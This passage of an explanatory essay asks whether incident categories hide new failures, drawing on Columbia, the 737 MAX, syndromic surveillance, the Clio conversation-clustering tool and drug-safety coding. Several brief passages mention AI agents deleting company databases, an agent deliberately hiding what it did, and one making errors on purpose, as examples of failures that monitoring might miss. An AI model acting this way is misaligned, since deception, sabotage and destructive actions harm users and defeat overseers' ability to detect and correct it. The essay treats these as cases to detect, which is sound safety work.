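Engineers also relied on a familiar formula, Crater, to estimate the damage to the tiles. Earlier researchers had checked it against debris of up to three cubic inches, and the board estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted this, partly because the formula had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. They concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight, although they stressed how uncertain it was.

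NASA's records had gaps of the kind that Lundberg and colleagues would expect. Foam had come off the same fitting on two flights in the 1990s, but nobody noticed until the board asked NASA to review old images. In October 2002, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the fitting would not lose foam. The board counted seven losses on the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one flight in ten.

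### An old checklist for a new 737 MAX failure

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing did consider that MCAS might activate by mistake, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a "runaway stabilizer", a known failure with an established procedure. They would hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot, flip two switches to cut power to the stabilizer's motor and adjust the stabilizer by hand. Partly because it expected this response, Boeing rated the hazard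 "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements were.

Boeing checked its assumption in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. The test pilots saw the nose drop and felt the controls grow heavier, but did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response.

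Three crews faced this failure, and they responded differently:

- In October 2018 the crew of a Lion Air flight noticed the pattern after several nose-down movements. The captain used the cutout switches, and the crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes before losing control. All 189 people on board died.
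- In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches were on again shortly before the crash, when the stabilizer moved once more. All 157 people on board died.

The old procedure worked for the first crew, but Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the failure as one they knew. Boeing expected them to identify a runaway stabilizer from continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds and, if the pilots corrected it, could start again five seconds later. An engineer would see both failures as a stabilizer moving when it should not, but they could look quite different to a pilot surrounded by alarms.

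Important details may also have been lost between the two Lion Air flights. After landing, the first captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's list of the problems the captain reported does not include the repeated nose-down movements. If the captain left them out, the next crew could not have learned about the most useful clue.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator expanded the runaway stabilizer procedure to cover faulty sensor readings. It described the signs to look for and told pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. Using an existing category probably made this warning quicker to write and easier to understand. But the warning relied on pilots to diagnose the problem amid the alarms, and it did not prevent the second crash. It is unclear whether a different classification would have prevented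 it. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB worked from preliminary information and that its chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

### Would people have done better without categories?

Defenders of categories can reply that other pressures explain these disasters better. NASA had promised to launch a major part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Treating the foam as a serious threat might have forced them to delay the next flight. In its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, the board gave organisational and historical causes as much weight as the physical cause.

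One email suggests that at least one NASA manager doubted the reasoning behind the label but relied on it anyway. Five days after the launch, the head of Columbia's mission management team wrote that the case for flying after October's foam loss "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the meeting that accepted it. A manager with such doubts would probably have found another justification if the label had not existed.

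The 737 MAX crashes had other causes too. A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS, and the NTSB notes that design, training and earlier experience all affect how pilots respond to a failure. Removing the runaway stabilizer category would have made matters worse, because the first Lion Air crew would have had no runaway stabilizer checklist to use.

Columbia also supports McGregor's side, because the managers had a better precedent available than the one they used. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off another shuttle, Atlantis, during launch. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera as soon as it learned of the strike. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, without which hot gas might have burned through. The board considered this a strong warning that managers should have remembered in 2003, and blamed NASA's poor institutional memory.

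The reply refutes the idea that people would notice more without categories. It works less well against the narrower argument that a label can determine how much attention an event gets before anyone has checked whether it matches the earlier cases. Schedule pressure gave NASA's managers a reason to want less scrutiny, and calling an event "in-family" was an accepted way to justify it. Boeing based the safety requirements for MCAS partly on an assumption about a familiar failure, years before any airline pilot encountered the new one. In both cases the event did resemble earlier ones, but not in the feature that made it dangerous.

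The Columbia case also shows that adding a category for new problems is not enough. NASA had one and used it correctly on the first day. The classification would have offered more protection if managers had followed its procedure, or if NASA had required anyone calling the strike "in-family" to first explain why a hit on the wing was comparable to a hit on a booster.

Neither case shows how often familiar labels mislead people. Investigators studied them because they ended in disaster, and nobody has counted how often a familiar label led to the right response. Medicine safety reporting allows a fairer test, because its staff code large numbers of reports whether or not they turn out to matter. The argument also applies less to a public archive such as AIID, where nobody has to act on a label, than to triage inside an AI company, where a label can determine who investigates and whether a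 product stays in use.

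## A third view: use the categories to find the reports that do not fit

New York City's health department sorts emergency room visits into syndromes, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness, and watches for unusual increases. In *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022) argue that this method works for known illnesses but can hide new ones. A few strange cases may be grouped with a common illness or split among several syndromes, so the outbreak has to grow before anyone notices it. Nobles and colleagues would keep the syndromes and add a "safety net", a second system that searches for cases the syndromes describe badly.

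People who hold the third view think a taxonomy of AI incidents can warn of a new failure only if someone measures how badly each report fits the categories and someone is required to read the reports that fit worst. NASA's "out-of-family" label lacked the second safeguard, because staff could stop using the label.

A group of unusual cases is easier to detect in a category that normally has few cases. *Semantic Scan* (Maurya, Dyer and colleagues, 2016), whose method Nobles and colleagues extended, scores an increase as C × ln(C/B) + B − C, where C is the number of cases observed and B is the number expected. Suppose six people arrive with a new illness. Adding them to a syndrome that normally has 20 cases raises the count to 26 and gives a score of only 0.8, while adding them to a category that normally has two raises the count to eight and gives a score of 5.1.

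### Leftover reports and doubtful labels

The simplest method is a residual category, such as "other" or "unknown", with a rule for reviewing it. A coder who finds no suitable category for a report puts it there and writes a sentence explaining why it did not fit elsewhere. At fixed intervals, a named person reads these reports and groups them by mechanism. If two or more share a mechanism, that person proposes a new category or issues a warning.

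The AI Incident Database's "issues" category began similarly, as a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents. But McGregor and colleagues proposed it to separate potential harms from actual events, so it did not describe a new kind of failure.

New York's epidemiologists came closer after Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, when they read the emergency room records and noticed more mentions of "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen". Storm damage had closed the clinics that normally provided these treatments. According to Nobles and colleagues, the epidemiologists then created a "needs medication" syndrome. They could do this because the original wording was still available.

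A residual category can also grow too large to be useful. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the AI techniques of a decade ago would now put most incidents in "other", because it predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such a large "other" category would be a good reason to replace the taxonomy, but it would not help anyone find one new failure among the hundreds of reports in it.

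Another method is to attach a confidence level to each label and review the doubtful ones. GMF's "known" and "potential" labels are an example, but annotators use them to record how sure they are of the facts. A "potential" label may mean only that the news reports left out technical detail about an ordinary incident. To find new failures, coders would need a separate score for how well the best category describes the facts they do have. They would then read the detailed reports with poor fit scores first.

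In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) developed a more informative kind of partial match. They start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. A language model then sorts incidents into full and partial matches. If the question concerns teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, an adult's suicide and a teenager's suicide attempt are both partial matches. If there are many partial matches for each full one, the question may be too narrow, and analysts can revise it.

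Mengesha and colleagues designed this to measure trends in known harms. If experts' plausible range for a number spans more than a factor of 100, the analysts give no estimate and report that as a finding. Each partial match has a stated reason, which is the useful part for spotting new failures. An incident that caused a familiar harm in an unfamiliar way could be a new combination.

### A threshold for "no known match"

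Software can also measure fit by comparing a report's text with past incidents, and flag the report if none of them meets a similarity threshold. The matching tool that Russo and colleagues built for AIID already calculates these similarities, so adding a threshold would be a small change.

The flag could keep a responder from relying on a poor precedent. Zhang and colleagues found that relevant past incidents greatly improved a language model's diagnoses, but randomly chosen ones raised its scores by only 5.9%. A ranked list of past incidents therefore helps little when none of them is relevant, although to the reader it looks much the same as a list of relevant ones.

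The similarity measure has to suit the kind of incident. Chen and colleagues multiply the similarity between two incidents by e^(−0.3 × time gap), so it shrinks as the gap grows. If the gap is in days, an identical incident from ten days ago keeps 5% of its score. This makes sense for Microsoft's email service, where problems tend to recur within weeks. But the PocketOS deletion came nine months after Replit's, and with this weighting even an exact repeat would have looked new.

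Adding flagged reports to the set that new reports are compared against can also make similar reports harder to flag later. *How to detect novelty in textual data streams?* (Christophe, Velcin and colleagues, 2019) tested a method that flags documents far from their nearest neighbours. The method worked until enough documents on the new topic had arrived that they were each other's nearest neighbours and no longer stood out. Database maintainers could avoid this by keeping flagged reports out of the comparison set until someone has reviewed them.

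### Clustering without preset categories

A threshold applies to one report at a time. Clustering compares reports with each other, so it can find a suspicious group whose members look harmless individually. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that the AI company Anthropic built to do this with people's conversations with its Claude models. It works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done.
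2. The software turns one of these attributes into an embedding and groups similar conversations.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The software arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Staff browse the result as a map, which they can colour by features such as growth rate or safety score.

Clio does not need anyone to choose the categories in advance, and a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the right broad category 94% of the time. But the test covered only topics that the test's designers had chosen, so it did not measure how well Clio finds new ones.

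Anthropic used Clio to look for "unknown unknowns" before the 2024 US elections and after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. In other work, Clio grouped together a large set of conversations in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policies already banned. These cases show that clustering can uncover misuse that other safeguards miss, but none is clearly a new kind of failure.

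Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. Privacy rules can make this worse, because Clio normally discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum and restricts who can see the results. Outside researchers who received only the privacy-protected results could miss a new failure in its early stages.

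### Reports that coders dispute

Disagreement between coders is another sign of poor fit. It is easy to measure when two people already label each incident, as CSET's annotators do. The database's staff can save each coder's first label before the coders confer, count the disputes in each category every month, and read the disputed reports when the count rises above its usual level. They need to compare against the usual level because categories overlap, so coders will often disagree about familiar incidents. Agreement does not prove a good fit, since two coders with the same training may choose the same wrong label.

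Tamkin and colleagues tried an automated version, comparing how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning another language model rated it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers examined the groups where they differed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Both were mistakes in applying existing rules. Such mistakes probably cause more of the disagreements than new kinds of failure do.

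### How many flags would be right?

All these methods have to find a few new failures among many familiar ones. Suppose a database receives 1,000 reports a month, five of which describe new kinds of failure, and a detector catches 80% of those five but wrongly flags 5% of the other 995. It would flag four reports correctly and about 50 wrongly, so reviewers would have to read about 13 flagged reports for each new failure they found.

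This may be worthwhile if a review takes an hour and the failure could kill someone. *Using temporal IDF for efficient novelty detection in text streams* (2014) describes a standard way to make that judgment. The expected cost per report is:

(cost of a miss × miss rate × share of reports that are new) + (cost of a false flag × false-flag rate × share that are not)

Suppose a stricter threshold would catch only 60% of new failures but wrongly flag 2% of the other reports, producing three correct flags and about 20 false ones. By this formula, the stricter threshold is better unless missing a new failure is more than about 30 times as bad as a false flag. For a database of AI harms, a miss could easily be that bad, but only if someone would have acted on the warning.

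Reviewers can also reduce false flags by requiring a second, similar flag or by reading only severe cases. The table shows the effect of these rules on the original detector, assuming that one in ten false flags resembles another flag and one in ten is severe.

| Rule | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Must recur; all five new reports describe one failure | 4 | 5 | 44% |
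| Must recur; the five describe five different failures | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Must be severe; one in ten new failures is severe | 0.4 | 5 | 7% |
| Must be severe; half of new failures are severe | 2 | 5 | 29% |

Requiring recurrence works very well for a failure that spreads quickly, but it can't catch one that has occurred only once. It also delays detection. If a new failure produces one report a month, the first flag will come after 1.25 months on average and the second after 2.5 months. The severity rule reduces the workload, but it makes flags more reliable only if new failures are severe more often than the reports the detector flags by mistake. It would also discard most near misses.

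A realistic trial in New York gave somewhat better results than the 7% in the example. Nobles and colleagues ran their system on more than 28 million emergency visits from 2010 to 2016 and had health department staff rate the 500 highest-scoring clusters. The staff did not know whether a cluster came from the new system or an older keyword-based method. They judged 64% of the new system's clusters to be meaningful groups of cases, compared with 49% for the older method. But only 26 (13%) of the new system's top 200 clusters were highly relevant to public health. Many of the others were real but routine, including 28 groups of traffic accidents.

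### Removing a category to test a detector

Researchers cannot easily test a detector on failures that nobody has recognised yet, but they can pretend not to know about an old one. A fair test would go as follows:

1. Remove one category from a historical database, along with all its records.
2. Let the detector learn from what remains, up to a chosen date.
3. Replay later reports in date order, including those from the removed category.
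4. Count how many of those reports arrive before the detector flags the gap, and how many false flags it raises along the way.

Researchers would then repeat this with other categories. The date order is essential. *Game Rewards Vulnerabilities* (2024), which tests software that detects security flaws, lets the software learn only from flaws known at the time.

Maurya and colleagues ran a close equivalent with medical records. They used records of about 340,000 visits to ten hospitals in the Pittsburgh area from 2003 to 2005, each with a few words from a nurse about the patient's complaint and a diagnosis code added later. They took the ten most common codes and, one code at a time, removed the complaints with that code. For each code, they created ten simulated outbreaks by putting some of the removed complaints back in a pattern based on an airborne release of anthrax. The detector used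 the nurses' words but not the codes.

The detector first learned 25 "topics", or sets of words that tend to occur together, from the 2003 records. It then learned another 25 from the latest three days of records, adjusting them to capture what the old topics explained poorly. Finally, it looked for neighbourhoods with more cases of a new topic than expected. The aim was to find unusual combinations of words, even if each word was common.

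When set to give one false alarm a month, the detector found 92% of the 100 outbreaks, after five days on average. Three other methods found 77% to 81% and took more than six days. Maurya and colleagues repeated the test with Yelp reviews of Las Vegas restaurants, removing one type of cuisine at a time. Their detector found 97% of the simulated booms, after 2.4 days on average.

These results show that software can detect a missing category without anyone describing it. But the simulated events were much larger than a new kind of AI failure is likely to be at first. The restaurant test added about 20 reviews on the first day, 40 on the second and 60 on the third, so roughly 60 to 120 had arrived before the detector reacted. Four of the MIT subdomains for AI system failures together contain only eight incidents. The simulated outbreaks were also concentrated in particular neighbourhoods, and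 AI incidents may have no such pattern.

Christophe and colleagues found much weaker performance when they tested five methods on artificial text. Their project began at the French power company EDF, where the preset categories for customer complaints were going out of date. Each test had nine stable topics and one new one. Results were low overall, and most methods did worse when the new topic used similar words to the old ones. Two methods they tested for speed also did worse when the new topic grew slowly. These methods mostly counted words, so modern language models might do better. But reports of a new AI failure are likely to increase slowly and use familiar wording.

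Nobody appears to have published a removed-category test on AI incidents. Russo and colleagues' work is probably the nearest, but every report they tested had a correct match. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) follows the date rule in a test on security flaws in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The test takes detection rules from 229 security notices published before April 2026 and applies them once to 217 later ones, but it does not remove a category. Even in public health, *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) found very few methods for detecting outbreaks without preset syndromes.

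AIID has enough dated reports for a first attempt, but two problems would make the results look too good. The training data of a 2026 language model already covers deepfakes and prompt injection, so removing those categories from the database would not remove them from the model. Researchers would need an older model or one trained only on earlier text. The second problem is that journalists use a failure's established name once it has one. A fair test would therefore concentrate on the earliest reports, from before the name was common, and many categories may have only a few of these.

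### New words and familiar words

Software that compares text can flag unusual wording as a new mechanism. According to Nobles and colleagues, a nurse who repeats a typing error or a hospital that changes its record system can set off a false alarm. In AI reports, a new product name or a fashionable term could have the same effect. A report that an unfamiliar agent had "nuked" a company's "vector store" might score as highly unusual, although it describes another deleted database. Correcting spelling and replacing product names with general descriptions would help prevent these false alarms.

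A new mechanism is harder to detect when people describe it in familiar words, as with Covid-19, whose common symptoms include cough and fever. Nobles and colleagues later ran their system on New York's emergency records from March to June 2020. The city confirmed its first case on March 1. Among the 33 highest-scoring clusters, the first that was probably due to Covid was on March 18, with a possible one the day before. Only ten of the 29 clusters from the following weeks included the words "covid", "19" or "coronavirus", so the system could find the disease from ordinary symptoms. However, it could do so only once large numbers of patients were arriving. Smaller clusters may have appeared earlier with lower scores.

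AI failures can be just as hard to distinguish by their descriptions. If an agent deliberately hides what it did, a user may report only that it made a mistake and gave false information. Thousands of reports about unreliable chatbots use similar words, so the software would find a close match. A reviewer could catch the mismatch by asking whether the usual remedy for the closest category, a more capable model, would have prevented the harm. Answering this question takes longer than computing a similarity score, but it directly tests whether the old category suggests the right remedy.

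### An "other" box that nobody reads

Every method depends on someone reading the flagged reports. Nobles and colleagues estimate that checking their system's results would take a few minutes each morning, plus time to follow up anything serious. Sidhu and colleagues are less optimistic about AI companies, where automated monitors can produce so many alerts that checking them is a large burden. If 93% of flags are wrong, reviewers may reasonably start to skim them.

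Feedback from reviewers can reduce this burden. In a second trial, New York health staff labelled clusters as worth monitoring, safe to ignore or meaningless, and one version of the system learned from these labels every two weeks. Over nine months of past data, this version found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for a version that did not learn. It showed staff three clusters similar to ones they had chosen to ignore, while the other version showed 78.

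However, "ignore" is itself a category, and it can hide new failures, as critics of taxonomies fear. If staff tell the system to ignore traffic accidents, it may also ignore a series of crashes caused by a new drug. An AI company that suppressed alerts about harmless coding errors could miss an agent that had begun making them deliberately. Reviewers could limit this risk by reading a random sample of the ignored reports each month.

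AIID's editors read unusual reports, and Paeth and colleagues say they have revised their guidelines over the years in response to new harms. But the editors read each report when it arrives, before it has a risk label, so they may never learn that an unusual report fit its label badly.

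## Does coding hide new harms? Evidence from medicine safety reporting

For decades, medicine safety agencies have sorted suspected side effects under standard terms and searched the sorted reports for signals of harm. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a harm that deserves checking. Balocco, Aronson and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance by Using International Nonproprietary Name (INN) Stems*, quote a longer definition, which adds that the link must be likely enough to justify verifying it. Investigators may still find no link.

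Many of these harms are new only in the sense that nobody has yet connected the drug, which has a name, with the illness, which has a code. One of Balocco and colleagues' examples is efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. Four patients out of about 46,000 developed a rare brain disease that doctors already knew but had never associated with psoriasis treatment. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2009. Codes can help find new combinations like this because the drug and the disease each already have one, but a harm that has no code is a harder test of a coding system.

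### From a symptom to a code

*Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) describes how a symptom becomes a code during a drug trial. The patient may not mention the symptom. The doctor interprets it in medical terms and may leave it out if it seems unrelated to the drug, so a new harm can be lost before anyone has to classify it. If the doctor records it, a coder employed by the trial's sponsor translates the description into a term from a medical dictionary.

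The usual dictionary is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which has five levels. Coders pick from thousands of terms at the lowest level, many of them synonyms or alternative spellings. Each is linked to a "preferred term", which stands for one medical concept. MedDRA had more than 18,000 preferred terms when Schroll and colleagues reviewed it. The top level consists of broad classes, such as disorders of the liver and bile ducts. Companies cannot add terms themselves, but they can propose them for its twice-yearly updates.

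Once a drug is on the market, agencies rely mainly on reports from doctors, patients and companies. Crooks (1977), in *The Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, described the early British system, in which doctors reported suspected reactions on a "yellow card". Medically qualified staff read the new cards twice a week, before coding staff prepared them for the computer. If a card looked important, the agency could send a field worker to talk to the doctor.

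### How regulators search the codes

Reading everything is no longer practical. The World Health Organization's database received more than 2.7 million new reports in 2019, according to Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*. Agencies therefore also use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a harm makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

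PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of the drug's reports that include the harm, and b is the number that do not; c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. A PRR of 1 means the harm appears in the same proportion of reports for the drug as for all other drugs.

The usual screening rule flags a drug-harm pair if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the drug and the harm were unrelated.

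Suppose a drug has 400 reports, and 12 of them mention a particular harm. Among 100,000 reports on other drugs, 200 mention it. The shares are 3% and 0.2%, so the PRR is 15. Chi-squared is about 148, and the rule flags the drug easily.

Suppose instead that the 12 patients described the harm in different ways, and coders spread their reports over six codes, with two reports each. If the 200 other reports are spread in the same way, each code has about 33 of them. The PRR for each code is still 15, and chi-squared is still about 25. But no code has the minimum of three reports from these patients, so the rule flags nothing. Removing the minimum would be a poor solution, because a single report under one of these codes would give a PRR of 7.5 and can easily be a coincidence.

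Analysts can restore the signal by grouping the six codes and counting them as one harm, but they lose it again if the group is too broad. For example, if they use a class that covers 5,000 of the 100,000 other reports, the drug's reports in that class would include the original 12 and about 19 ordinary cases of other conditions.

| How analysts count the harm | The drug's reports (of 400) | Other drugs' reports (of 100,000) | PRR | Result |
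|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code | 12 | 200 | 15 | Flagged |
| Six separate codes | 2 each | About 33 each | 15 each | Missed: too few reports |
| The six codes as a group | 12 | 200 | 15 | Flagged |
| A broad class | 31 | 5,000 | 1.55 | Missed: PRR too low |

### What grouping costs

Grouping works only if someone knows which codes belong together, which is easy for a familiar condition. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, combined five codes for inflammation of the pancreas, and several for liver failure, to study harms that were already established. With a new condition, an analyst may not realise that six small counts all refer to the same condition. Software that clusters reports by their original wording might suggest a group, but a person would still have to decide whether it made medical sense.

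MedDRA's own structure can split reports of one problem between classes. "Hepatic function abnormal" belongs to the liver class, while "liver function test abnormal" belongs to a class for investigations, so a summary by class would count them separately.

Grouping events can also hide important differences. Schroll and colleagues point out that "gastrointestinal events" may include both nausea and bleeding ulcers. A drug that caused a few more ulcers and slightly less nausea might look harmless. And if analysts choose the groups after seeing the data, as expert guidance on MedDRA allowed, they can pick groups that make a signal appear or disappear.

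### How often coders disagree

Schroll and colleagues searched for every study of how reliably people code side effects in trials and found only one that compared coders with each other. In that study, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. They disagreed on only about 5% higher up the hierarchy, which suggests that many of the conflicting terms were closely related. A medical committee judged 8% of the codes inaccurate even though the coders had found those events easy to code.

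These error rates are too low to hide a harm that appears in dozens of reports. They matter more for a harm that appears in only three or four, because one miscoded report can take the count below the minimum.

Schroll and colleagues concluded that MedDRA had made signals much harder to detect, because it divides events among so many terms. In one study they reviewed, 315 terms from an older dictionary corresponded to 943 in MedDRA. But their conclusion is based on the number of terms, and none of the 12 sources in the review counted real signals that analysts had missed because of the splitting. Another study in the review found that MedDRA had an acceptable match for 90% of the events in a trial, compared with 62% for an older dictionary. A finer dictionary therefore preserves more of what the doctor wrote, which helps anyone who reads individual records, but it leaves fewer reports under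 each term for a statistical test.

The clearest example of a code hiding a harm comes from a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The original report called the drug "generally well tolerated", although "emotional lability" was unusually common among those who took it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and independent experts later found that coders had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies, and had coded other suicidal patients under aggression or worsening depression. Schroll and colleagues think the miscoding was probably deliberate. If so, better categories would not have prevented it. The reviewers uncovered it because they could check the codes against fuller information about the patients.

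Coders can also obscure suicide attempts by following the rules. Under the expert guidance, they were to code "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the description clearly stated that the patient meant to die. They were to code an intentional overdose as "overdose". These rules stop coders from guessing at motives, but they split what may be one harm across several terms.

### How long signals take to appear

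Hashiguchi and colleagues measured how soon disproportionality analysis would have detected six side effects in FDA data. Three were already on the drug's label at launch, and signals for them appeared within 2 to 10 months. The FDA added the other three to the label later, and signals for those took 18 to 44 months to appear. The table shows the range across three statistical methods.

| Drug and unlisted harm | First FDA advisory | Signal appeared | Months after launch | Months if doctors and companies had reported within 15 days |
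|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | January 2006 | Late 2005 to early 2006 | 18–23 | 9–11 |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | November 2007 | Late 2007 to early 2008 | 19–24 | 7–12 |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | October 2007 | Early to late 2008 | 33–44 | 0–5 |

Only one of the nine combinations of drug and statistical method gave a signal in a quarter before the FDA's first advisory. For exenatide, all three methods gave signals after the advisory. The FDA may still have learned of the problems from the same reports, if its staff read them individually or had other evidence to go with them.

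The last column suggests that slow reporting caused much of the delay. Before the advisories, the median time from the start of the side effect to the report was 173 to 327.5 days for the unlisted harms, compared with 99 to 125.5 days for the listed ones. For telithromycin, the median fell from 327.5 days to 16 after the advisory. But the estimate of what prompt reporting would have achieved is probably too optimistic, because some doctors may have reported an old case only after learning from the advisory what to look for. The study also included only six side effects, all of which had attracted heavy media coverage.

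Khouri and colleagues ran a larger test with 165 drug-harm pairs that experts accept as real and 234 that they consider false. A standard analysis missed 36% of the real pairs and wrongly flagged 7% of the false ones. With only reports from a drug's first five years on the market, the analysis missed 60% of the real pairs. About half of all the pairs had too few reports in those years to produce a result. The test favoured the analysis because the four harms in these pairs were well known and the researchers had grouped the relevant codes in advance.

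The results also depended heavily on the method. Khouri and colleagues analysed each pair in seven ways, such as counting only serious cases or only reports from health professionals. About 60% of the pairs gave a signal in some analyses but not in others. The median was five signals out of seven for real side effects and zero for false ones, so an analyst learns more from running several analyses than from relying on one.

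### How many signals anyone confirms

Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected new side effects of 24 drugs, which researchers had published after disproportionality analyses. By June 2023, they had found no study that confirmed any of them. Hardly anyone had tested these suspected effects, so they may not all be false alarms. The one relevant follow-up, on antiviral drugs and miscarriage, found no link. The same group had earlier followed up 63 published case reports. Almost six years later, 52 had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies had supported three.

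A detector offers little protection if it produces signals faster than people can check them. Loke and colleagues note that anyone can now run hundreds of comparisons on public data with an online calculator. Reviewers of flagged AI incidents would face the same problem if outside researchers could generate flags with less effort than database staff or developers need to investigate them.

Coded reporting systems have nevertheless found harms. *Contribution of Yellow Cards to identifying safety issues*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), lists many safety issues that yellow cards helped identify, and states that many were unknown until the cards arrived. Crooks credited the scheme with linking the oestrogen dose in contraceptive pills to blood clots, and two other drugs to jaundice. Clots and jaundice were already recognised conditions, so these too were new combinations of drug and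 condition.

### Practolol and the doctors who noticed

Practolol (sold as Eraldin), a heart drug that reached British patients in 1970, caused a condition that doctors had not seen before. *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration* (Wright, 1975) described 27 patients with dry, scarred eyes, three of whom had profound loss of sight. Some also had rashes, damaged hearing or a form of peritonitis that left fibrous tissue in the abdomen. Most symptoms improved when patients stopped taking the drug, but many patients still produced too few tears.

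A letter in a medical journal brought the eye damage to light, according to a Medicines Commission report that an MP read out in Parliament, recorded in Hansard, the parliamentary record. In the nearly three years before the letter, the safety committee had received only one report of the damage through the official scheme. Afterwards, doctors reported more than 200 cases that had already occurred.

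According to Hansard, a health minister told MPs that the committee became aware of possible skin and eye disorders with practolol in June 1974. The drug was in wide use by then, and total sales eventually reached about 250,000 patient-years of treatment. The committee had received other reports on the drug earlier, but they were "not of a nature to cause serious concern". The manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975.

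By November 1978, the committee had received 2,185 reports of suspected reactions to practolol, according to an answer in Hansard (1978). The reports mentioned skin reactions 1,256 times, eye damage about 1,130 times, deafness 309 times and peritonitis 197 times. Most of the reactions had occurred in or before 1974, but doctors had not reported them at the time.

Coding cannot explain this failure, because there was only one report of eye damage and the screening rule required at least three. Under-reporting was a much larger problem. Crooks gives an example from 1966, when 53 women died of blood clots while taking the contraceptive pill. Their family doctors knew they were taking it but had reported only two of the deaths.

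A family doctor with one dry-eyed patient had little reason to suspect the heart drug practolol, but a doctor who saw many patients with the same unusual scarring could ask what they had in common. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced the discovery of 18 important side effects and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report, as it was for practolol.

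Coding might still have obscured the practolol syndrome even if the reports had arrived on time. Its symptoms affected the eyes, skin, ears and abdomen, so a dictionary organised by body system would have separated them. The later reports mentioned an average of about 1.6 types of harm each, so someone who read whole reports could have seen eye damage and a rash in the same patient. A table that counted each code separately would not have shown that they occurred together.

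This example also partly supports McGregor's side. Once doctors had a description to compare their patients with, they quickly recognised hundreds of old cases. The published category helped them identify repeats, although someone had to notice the first cluster without one.

### Deaths filed under other headings

The FDA collects reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Whoever files a report classifies it as a death, injury, malfunction or other event. The FDA requires the reporter to choose "death" if the device may have contributed to a patient's death or if the cause of death is unknown.

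Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, used software to search the reports' written descriptions for patients who had died. According to the summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, about 17% of the events that ended in death were filed under categories other than death, so anyone who looked only at the death category would have missed them.

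The FDA disputed the implication. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a spokesperson said that a word like "death" in a report does not automatically make it a death report. For example, the patient may have died of an unrelated illness. But the rule also covers deaths whose cause is unknown, so a reporter needs some evidence before choosing a milder heading.

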